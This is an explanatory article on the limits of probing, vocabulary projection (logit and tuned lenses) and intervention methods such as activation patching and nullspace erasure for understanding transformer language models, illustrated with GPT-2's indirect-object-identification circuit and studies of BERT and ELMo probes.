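# Limitations of probing, vocabulary projection and intervention experiments for understanding transformers

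## Three tools for looking inside a transformer

Transformer language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers design the training procedure, but the training itself sets the numbers inside the model, and nobody records what each number is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and much of their work relies on three tools. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the model's internal numbers. Vocabulary projection treats those numbers as if they were the model's output and converts them into words. An intervention changes some of the numbers while the model runs, to see what happens to the output. Other researchers study how much a successful result with each tool proves.

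### The parts of the model that the tools use

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and from then on keeps one vector per position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, each vector has 768 entries.

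The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position; it computes an update and adds it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_l is the vector after layer l. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An "activation" is any number or vector that the model computes during a run.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the vector at the current position. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

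After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the scale of the normalisation is held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the logits into separate contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original token vector. We can therefore ask how much a single head added to the score of a single token.

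### A running example

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this kind:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The expected next word is "Mary". A simple procedure solves this task, called indirect object identification (IOI): find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of the sentences.

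The average probability of the right name was only 49%, partly because the sentence can also continue with "the" or "them". The logit difference compares only the two names, and a difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model is tiny by current standards, but the task is still a common test case because so much is known about how the model performs it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly for that reason.

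### Probes

Suppose that researchers want to know whether GPT-2 small has registered which name occurs twice. They run the model on many IOI sentences and record h at the last token, "to", after layer 8. They label each recording "first" or "second", according to where the repeated name stood in the opening clause. (In the running example John stood second.) Then they train a linear probe on the labelled recordings:

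p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per class, here two rows of 768 numbers, and b has one number per class. Training adjusts A and b but not the model. If the probe then labels new sentences far more accurately than chance, the property is decodable, meaning that a simple function of the activation recovers it.

Probes can also have hidden layers, which lets them detect properties stored in a more complicated form. This makes it hard to tell whether the model had represented the property or the probe computed it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises using simple probes where possible. With any probe, the researcher chooses a property and then looks for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers start from the parts of the network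 and try to find out what each one does.

### Vocabulary projection

The simplest form of vocabulary projection needs no labels and no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, as the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the step that the model itself applies only at the end:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

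The result is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as though the remaining layers did not exist.

These probabilities are not guaranteed to make sense. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer only adds to the vector, so there is no particular reason for the coordinates to change between layers. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also cautions that the lens shows only some of what an activation contains.

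TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library that gives access to a model's activations, applies the lens to eight IOI prompts at the last token and measures the logit difference between the two names after each layer. Until layer 7, the difference shows no preference for the right name. Almost all of the preference comes from the attention heads of layer 9, after which the unembedding matrix would give "Mary" a higher score than "John". The last two layers reduce the preference somewhat.

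Later versions correct h_l before unembedding it. The tuned lens replaces h_l with W_l h_l + b_l, where the matrix W_l and offset b_l are trained to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens instead uses J_l h_l, where the matrix J_l describes how a small change at layer l alters the final residual stream, averaged over many prompts and over the current and later positions.

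### Interventions

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the running example. The counterfactual prompt changes one word, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the counterfactual prompt, replace one activation with the saved one, and let the run continue. Writing LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the patch is

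change = LD(patched) − LD(counterfactual)

Researchers commonly divide this by the whole gap, LD(clean) − LD(counterfactual), so a score of 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

On the eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook, LD averages 3.55 on the clean runs and −3.55 on the counterfactual runs, so a patch that raises it to zero scores 0.5. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second occurrence of the name restores nearly the whole difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the last token. Patches at other positions have almost no effect. This suggests that the model detects the repetition where it occurs and that attention heads then carry the result to the end of the sentence.

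Ablation removes information without supplying an alternative answer, and what it tests depends on what replaces a component's output. The crudest method sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps what is constant across those sentences, such as their grammar, and removes what varies, such as the particular name that a head passes on. It also removes the information that a name is repeated, because no name occurs twice in those sentences. An average over IOI sentences would have kept that information.

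Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation, with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

For IOI, v could be the average difference between activations from sentences that repeat the first name and sentences that repeat the second. Adding it should push the model toward the other name. Researchers usually add such a vector to change behaviour, whereas they use patching and ablation mostly to locate what produces it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) organises its survey of the field around that distinction.

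### Three claims, none of which implies another

At best, a probe shows that a property can be decoded from an activation, a lens shows that the activation points toward certain words, and an intervention shows that the activation affects the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses IOI to illustrate that this effect is specific to the intervention used. If patching head 9.6 substantially changes the answer, the head contributes causally under that particular intervention. The paper classes probing as evidence of association only, and finds that interpretability claims often go beyond what their kind of evidence can support.

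*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that probing and patching can give different results in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. This second result is a little less certain, because the probe may have been too simple to detect the count. IOI probably contains a case like the first. After layer 8, a probe could presumably still tell that the second "John" is a repetition, because the residual stream accumulates what earlier layers wrote, but patches at that position no longer affect the answer.

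An activation can also affect the output without pointing toward any word. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition heads, have a large effect on the logit difference. They mainly write information about position, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to the second. Heads in later layers use this signal to determine where to attend, and only those later heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. No vocabulary entry corresponds to "not the second name", so the logit lens reveals little about the signal. A probe trained on the "first" and "second" labels should find it easily, which means decodable information need not point toward words either.

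Even when a component's output points toward the answer, the answer may not depend on that component. In the TransformerLens notebook, projecting the output of head 9.9 through the unembedding matrix attributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference to that head. Setting that output to zero at the last token would leave 0.57 if nothing else changed, but it leaves 2.92, largely because the outputs of other heads change and make up for most of the reduction. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

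The words a lens shows are more closely related to decodability, but they don't guarantee it. A lens reading describes a single activation, while decodability depends on differences between many activations. If the lens showed "Mary" on every prompt, whatever the right answer, the reading would be genuine, but a classifier could not use it to predict the answer. Where the readings vary with the right answer, the lens is itself nearly a linear probe, so the answer is decodable. This doesn't show that any other property is decodable, such as the position of the repeated name.

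### The list of shortcomings in 2024

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes limitations of all three tools to motivate its own method, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. According to the paper, probes need classes defined in advance, which is awkward when there are very many classes or when nobody knows what they should be. Vocabulary projections are much less accurate in early layers, and their output is often hard to interpret. All three tools are also limited in what they can express, since they return class probabilities or likely tokens rather than explanations in sentences.

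This list was a fair summary of the situation in 2024, but most of its criticisms are about how much the methods cover and how convenient they are. Only the one about early layers concerns accuracy, and the only criticism that applies to interventions is the general one that the methods reveal too little. The list leaves out the fact that decoding a property does not show that the model uses it, as well as the question of whether interventions can give misleading results.

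Those omissions matter more for what follows, which groups the evidence by kind of study. The evidence on probes includes proofs and control experiments on what accuracy means, experiments that remove what a probe has found, and tests on new data and in deployed systems. For vocabulary projection, researchers have compared the readings with the model's later output and collected cases in which the readings miss or mislabel information that is present. Studies of interventions examine unnatural internal states, components whose effects depend on one another, rival explanations that pass the same tests, and the resources interventions require. Studies that apply several tools to the same model come next, followed by an assessment of what the evidence supports.

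## Proofs and control experiments on what probe accuracy means

A probe can recover a quantity without error from a part of a network that has no effect on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Between the input and the output sit three hidden units, each a weighted sum of the inputs. For the input (2, 3, 4) they hold 5, 9 and 4:

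| Hidden unit | Computes | Value for (2, 3, 4) | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | i + j + k | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | k | 4 | 0 |

The output is (0 × 5) + (1 × 9) + (0 × 4) = 9.

The network adds i, j and k in a single step in unit 2, and nothing downstream uses units 1 and 3. Suppose a researcher instead suspects that it adds i and j first and then k, so that unit 1 should hold i + j and unit 3 should hold k. A probe can recover both values on every possible input, without training, by copying the value of the unit. The hypothesis is still wrong, because setting unit 1 to any other number does not change the output.

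Activation patching reveals the mistake. On the input (4, 5, 6), unit 1 holds 9. When we insert that value into unit 1 during a run on (1, 2, 3), a network that added k to unit 1 would output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6.

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their example proves that a network need not use the information a probe can decode, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that learn their weights from data. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can also decode unneeded information from trained models. They built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property (Belinkov describes the design in a 2021 review, *Probing Classifiers*). If every sentence were in the past tense, for instance, tense could not help a model with its task, and training would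 not reward keeping track of it. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the models' activations, so a trained network can evidently carry information that its task never required. Interventions, such as the experiments in the next section that erase a decoded property, can test whether a model uses what a probe finds.

### Why the information is there anyway

A short proof makes these leftovers unsurprising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the idea that a probe estimates how much an activation R reveals about a property T. The standard measure is mutual information:

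I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before we see the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a property with two equally likely values, H(T) is 1 bit. If the activation determines the value, H(T | R) is 0 and I(T; R) is 1 bit. If the activation is independent of the property, I(T; R) is 0.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. According to this theorem, applying a function to data cannot add information about anything. Here, S is the sentence and f(S) is the set of activations that the model computes from it.

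1. The activations are a function of the sentence, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)).
2. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, some function f⁻¹ turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying it cannot add information either, so I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S).
3. Both inequalities can hold only if I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S).

The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues wrote the proof with BERT in mind, a transformer that Google released in 2018, but it covers any model that meets the condition in step 2. They consider the condition mild, because sentences are countable and vectors are not, so an exact collision is vanishingly unlikely. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

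In the running example, the sentence determines which name occurs twice, so the activations at all positions together contain that fact before any attention head has compared the names. A powerful enough probe could compare the names itself. If it succeeded, we would learn something about the sentences rather than about GPT-2. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion about perfect probes in general.

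They also give advice that runs against the usual preference for simple probes. A real probe q is imperfect, so it yields only a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H_q is the probe's average loss in bits. A lower loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so anyone who wants to measure information should use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

Their experiments show that such a measurement can reveal little about a model. They probed BERT and fastText for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in eleven languages. FastText assigns each word one fixed vector and ignores context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39, so BERT's use of context removed only 0.16 bits more, or 4.4% of the total. Most of what looked like grammatical knowledge was information available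 from the word without its context. On a harder task, naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's advantage over fastText was larger but never exceeded about 12%.

The usual reply is that the proof treats every decoding function as equally available, which is false inside a model. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Transformer components are similarly limited. An attention head starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can readily pick up a property that lies along a direction, but not one that takes a long computation to extract. On this view, the layers of a model might make information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction is sensible to study and urged researchers to define it properly. They knew of almost no attempt to do so, and pointed out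 that counting a probe's layers would not be enough.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a practical way to distinguish the information a probe finds in a model's representations from what the probe learns in its own training. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which predate transformers. It has two layers that take context into account, on top of context-free word vectors. They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to predict 45 part-of-speech tags.

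For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might become an adverb, and would then be an adverb in every sentence. Such labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, in percentage points:

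| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the large MLP (a probe with a hidden layer) are practically tied. But the large MLP has also learned most of an arbitrary mapping from words to tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could come from the same ability, and the accuracy figure alone can't rule that out. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was then the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it didn't help here, and selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten worked much better and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

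Simpler probes are not always the better choice. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In the control version, each word always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. It apparently could not extract some of the information about sentence structure, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose the MLP in such a case.

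The control also cast doubt on earlier studies' conclusion that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was likewise more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe gets part of its accuracy there by recognising the word and guessing its usual tag. If so, the second layer might represent parts of speech at least as well. The experiment does not decide between this hypothesis and the earlier conclusion.

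Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks. They argued that knowing a language involves a lot of memorisation, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. The best possible probe for the control task has no learned parameters. It looks up each word in the training data and guesses the most common tag when the word is missing. They would rather compare a model's vectors with vectors chosen to be poorer, such as fastText's. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two kinds of control to be almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

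A more damaging objection is that random labels don't measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 small and on a copy with random parameters. If the task measured only the probe, accuracy should be the same on both. Instead, an MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the random copy, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. The trained activations helped because a random tag is still a function of the word, so an activation that makes the word easy to recognise also makes the tag easy to learn. Selectivity therefore penalises a representation for preserving the identity of words. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the two ELMo layers already depends on this effect, but the result contradicts their claim that only the probe can learn the control task.

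The choice of control can determine which method looks best. Li and colleagues compared a linear probe and an MLP with their own method, in which the model itself produces the label after reading the sentence and a short sequence of trained vectors. Their method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looked best on the randomised GPT-2, where low accuracy is a good sign because a method that extracts almost nothing from a random network is presumably adding little of its own. It identified 13.1% of the real tags, close to the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe identified 38.8% and the MLP 47.9%.

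### Untrained networks

An older control randomises the model instead of the labels. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used it on recurrent networks. As Hewitt and Liang report, probes on untrained networks identified parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. Probes on trained networks were clearly more accurate only when the probes had much less data to learn from. Zhang and Bowman also found that the identity of nearby words was easiest to recover from the untrained networks. These results fit the data-processing argument, because random weights scramble the information in a sentence without destroying it, and a probe with plenty of examples can learn to recover it.

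Hewitt and Liang obtained similar results when they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained recurrent network on top. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network's output, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's trained layers. An MLP probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on the trained second layer. Training the recurrent layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point at best, so a score of 97% is not by itself strong evidence that those layers have learned grammar.

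The result of such a baseline depends heavily on which parameters the researchers randomise. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, the accuracy of their MLP probe dropped from 94.0% to 47.9%. The word vectors may not account for the whole contrast with ELMo, because the models and probes also differ. Keeping the word vectors isolates what the later layers have learned, while resetting everything measures the effect of training as a whole. If a paper reports only "a random baseline", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

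### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Small training sets and small probes both reveal differences between real and spurious success, but researchers have to choose how small to make them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns these two restrictions into a single measure. A sender who has the activations and the correct labels must send the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the activations. A good probe reduces the number of bits, because a correct label to which the probe assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit to send, while one to which it assigns 1/8 takes three. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe.

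One version of the measure, the online code, pays this cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that portion and use the predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until all the labels have arrived. The total is

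L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. The total is small if a probe can learn the task from few examples. A second version charges for the probe's parameters directly. In Voita and Titov's experiments the two versions showed the same trends, which suggests that "learnable from little data" and "learnable with a small probe" are largely the same property.

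Voita and Titov used ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's random tags to compare accuracy with description length. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, as if the vectors encoded the random tags better. Description length gave the sensible order, with an online code of 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy got this comparison wrong in eight of ten probe configurations, and description length in none. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the random seed used to train the probe, while description length always ranked them the same way.

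The measure also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In one task, the probe labelled phrases by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 86.4% with trained weights and 77.6% with random ones. The online code was 570,000 bits long with trained weights and 1,081,000 with random ones.

Description length doesn't settle the argument about ELMo's layers. The code for the real tags is shorter on the first layer (96,000 bits) than on the second (115,000), but selectivity is higher on the second. Word identity probably explains this disagreement too. Words that are easy to recognise shorten the code for the real tags, and description length isn't corrected for that. The code for the random tags takes 515,000 bits on the first layer and 717,000 on the second, so words are easier to recognise from the first. Both rankings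 can then be right, because tags are easiest to extract from the first layer, while a probe on the second relies less on knowing the word.

A property can also be easy to extract without the model using it, as i + j is from unit 1 of the toy network. Ease of extraction and use may still go together in practice. Belinkov's review cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length was short. But it also cites work by Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who found a mismatch between the features that probes decode well and those that matter when a model is trained further. For now, a short description length is a reason to run an intervention, which is still needed to show that the model uses the property.

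### The same problems in recent work

Researchers have moved on from ELMo and now study hallucination and reasoning more often than nouns and verbs, but the same difficulties remain. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier claim that a handful of neurons detect and partly control hallucination, meaning answers that the facts do not support. They asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, each question ten times and kept the questions that it answered correctly either every time or never. They then trained a sparse probe to tell the two groups apart using the activity of 348,160 neurons. Training penalises the sum of the probe's absolute weights, which drives nearly all of them to exactly zero. The neurons whose weights are not zero are the supposed hallucination neurons.

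The probe worked well as a detector. It reached an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight neurons, and 0.811 on general trivia with nine. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other; 0.5 is guesswork.) The choice of neurons was much less stable. Cavus and colleagues repeated the trivia experiment, obtained ten neurons, and refitted the probe on five resampled versions of the data. For an average pair of refits, 47% of the neurons selected by either were selected by both. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, only one of the original ten was still among the ten highest-ranked.

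This happens because the neurons are correlated. Over three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and which one it keeps depends on chance features of the data. The results support the claim that these eight neurons predict hallucination, but not that hallucination is located in them. Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

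Probes that use every dimension have a milder version of the same weakness. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained each linear probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The least similar pair of the five typically scored 0.82. The difference between the average activations of the two classes was far more stable, at 0.99. The similarity between the probe weights and the pattern along which the classes differ was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. A classifier gives weight to some dimensions only to cancel noise in others, so its weight vector is a poor guide to how the model stores the property.

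High scores can also come from the format of the labels. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained regression models on BERT's input vectors to predict the properties that people had listed for everyday concepts. Many researchers take success at this task as a sign that the vectors encode the meaning of words. On one collection of 541 concepts, the predictions earned an F1 score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was high for such sparse data, since predicting the property lists from themselves earned only 0.27. Shuffled properties, which were meaningless but equally sparse, still scored 0.10, while completely random values scored 0.01.

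The figures don't fully support Abdelhalim and colleagues' conclusion that the scores reflect the structure of the data and not semantic knowledge. They describe the shuffled properties as nearly as predictable as the real ones, but the shuffled properties scored 0.10 and the real ones 0.25, with a similar gap in the other two collections. They also replaced the category of each concept (the information that a dog is an animal, say) with a random one, which lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. But the overall score had little room to fall, because all the other properties stayed in place. The experiment shows that a raw score of this kind can't be interpreted without both a ceiling and a shuffled baseline, but not that the vectors lack semantic information.

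Mehrafarin and Konstas devised position controls that are an example of the method working as it should. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They patched individual activations from the written steps into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the activation alone, whether its patch would produce the correct answer. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

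If patches from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. Hewitt and Liang's control, which assigns a random label to each word, would not catch this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas assigned random labels to positions instead. They also ran a stricter control in which they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. For Llama, the control probes reached 0.62 with random labels per position and 0.55 with shuffled labels, far below the 0.84 reached with the real labels. For Qwen, the control probes reached 0.60 and 0.53. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

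They also tested each probe only on questions that were not in its training data. Activations from a single chain are so similar that a random split would have let the probe identify the question.

### What a probe result supports

A successful probe shows that a function from a particular family can recover a property from a particular activation, on data like the test data. Each control rules out another explanation for this success. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on fixed word vectors shows whether context contributes, comparing it with that of a probe on an untrained network shows whether training contributes, and training the probe on random labels shows how much it could have memorised. Experiments with different confounds need different controls. For example, assigning a random label to each word suits probes for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it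 is less clear how to apply this control to whole sentences.

For some purposes, a probe only needs to predict accurately. A monitor that flags likely hallucinations, for example, can be useful whether or not the model itself uses the signal. But it must also work on new kinds of text, where many probes for truth have been unreliable.

Showing that a model "represents" a decoded property takes more than probe accuracy. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Probe accuracy bears directly on only the first condition, which is very easy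 to meet. In Yetman's example, a street map carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, although nobody who navigates by the map uses that information. By the data-processing argument, a language model's activations carry information about practically everything that its input determines.

Failed probes are harder to interpret than successful ones, because a probe gives only a lower bound on information, and a bound near zero is compatible with any amount. Early papers nevertheless often took low accuracy as a sign that a property was absent, or at least not present in a usable form. Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that probes can miss information that is present. In six of the eleven languages, their probes extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT's vectors than from fastText's. Under the assumptions of the proof,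 BERT's vectors contain at least as much of this information as fastText's, because the word can be recovered from its BERT vector, and the word determines its fastText vector. The best of 50 trained probes must therefore have missed some of the information in BERT's vectors.

A probe's failure is more informative when another probe succeeds on the same activations. If a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, the controls described above can help determine whether the MLP found the property or computed it. If every probe fails despite ample data, the property is probably hard for later layers to extract too, but this is only a reasonable guess because the model's layers have been trained far more than any probe. The middle layers of the object-counting vision transformers, where patching worked and probing largely failed, may be a counterexample.

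Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar case in Qwen. On a set of yes-or-no questions about what caused an event, their probe scored 0.52, close to chance and barely above the position controls. A probe trained on the activations of all questions together could barely distinguish patches that succeed from patches that fail. But when they averaged the two kinds of activation separately for each question and turned the model's internal state toward a direction built from the two averages, Qwen's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. This shows that the activations differed in a way that affected the output, though it isn't a practical way to improve Qwen at the task, because sorting the activations required the correct answers. One possible reason the probe failed to detect the difference is that an activation favouring "yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, which would leave no single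 direction for a linear probe to find. This cannot be the whole explanation, because probes did much better on some other yes-or-no tasks.

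## Removal experiments that test whether a model uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour, like the sum i + j in the toy network. Removal experiments test whether the model uses the property. Researchers find the directions that carry it, erase them from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In the running example, they could take the probe that reads from the last token which name occurs twice, erase the directions it relies on, and see whether the logit difference shrinks.

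Almost any damage to an activation makes a model perform worse, so researchers usually compare erasing the targeted directions with erasing an equal number of random ones. If erasing the targeted directions does clearly more harm, they conclude that the model was using the property.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A popular way to erase a property is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove gender from word vectors. For a property with two classes it works as follows:

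1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w: h ← h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

Suppose that activations have only two entries and that the first probe finds w = (0.6, 0.8). The activation h = (2, 1) has w·h = 2, so step 2 turns it into (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other activation's component along w also becomes 0, so this probe can no longer tell the activations apart. They now all lie on a line perpendicular to w. If the classes still differ in position along that line, a second probe will find the difference, and a second projection will move every activation to (0, 0).

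Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, but each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes some of them, up to one per class when there are more than two classes. INLP also protects only against linear probes. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

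### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from its final layer. The table gives their results when the word to be predicted is left unmasked in the input. BERT is normally 94% accurate on this task. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

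| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions erased | Word accuracy, random erasure | Word accuracy, targeted erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
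| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes find phrase boundaries quite easily, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. This figure alone is weak evidence, because a substantial correlation could be missed with only six points and because INLP erased 22 directions for one property and 738 for another. The two phrase-boundary results are clearer evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that removal has an effect.

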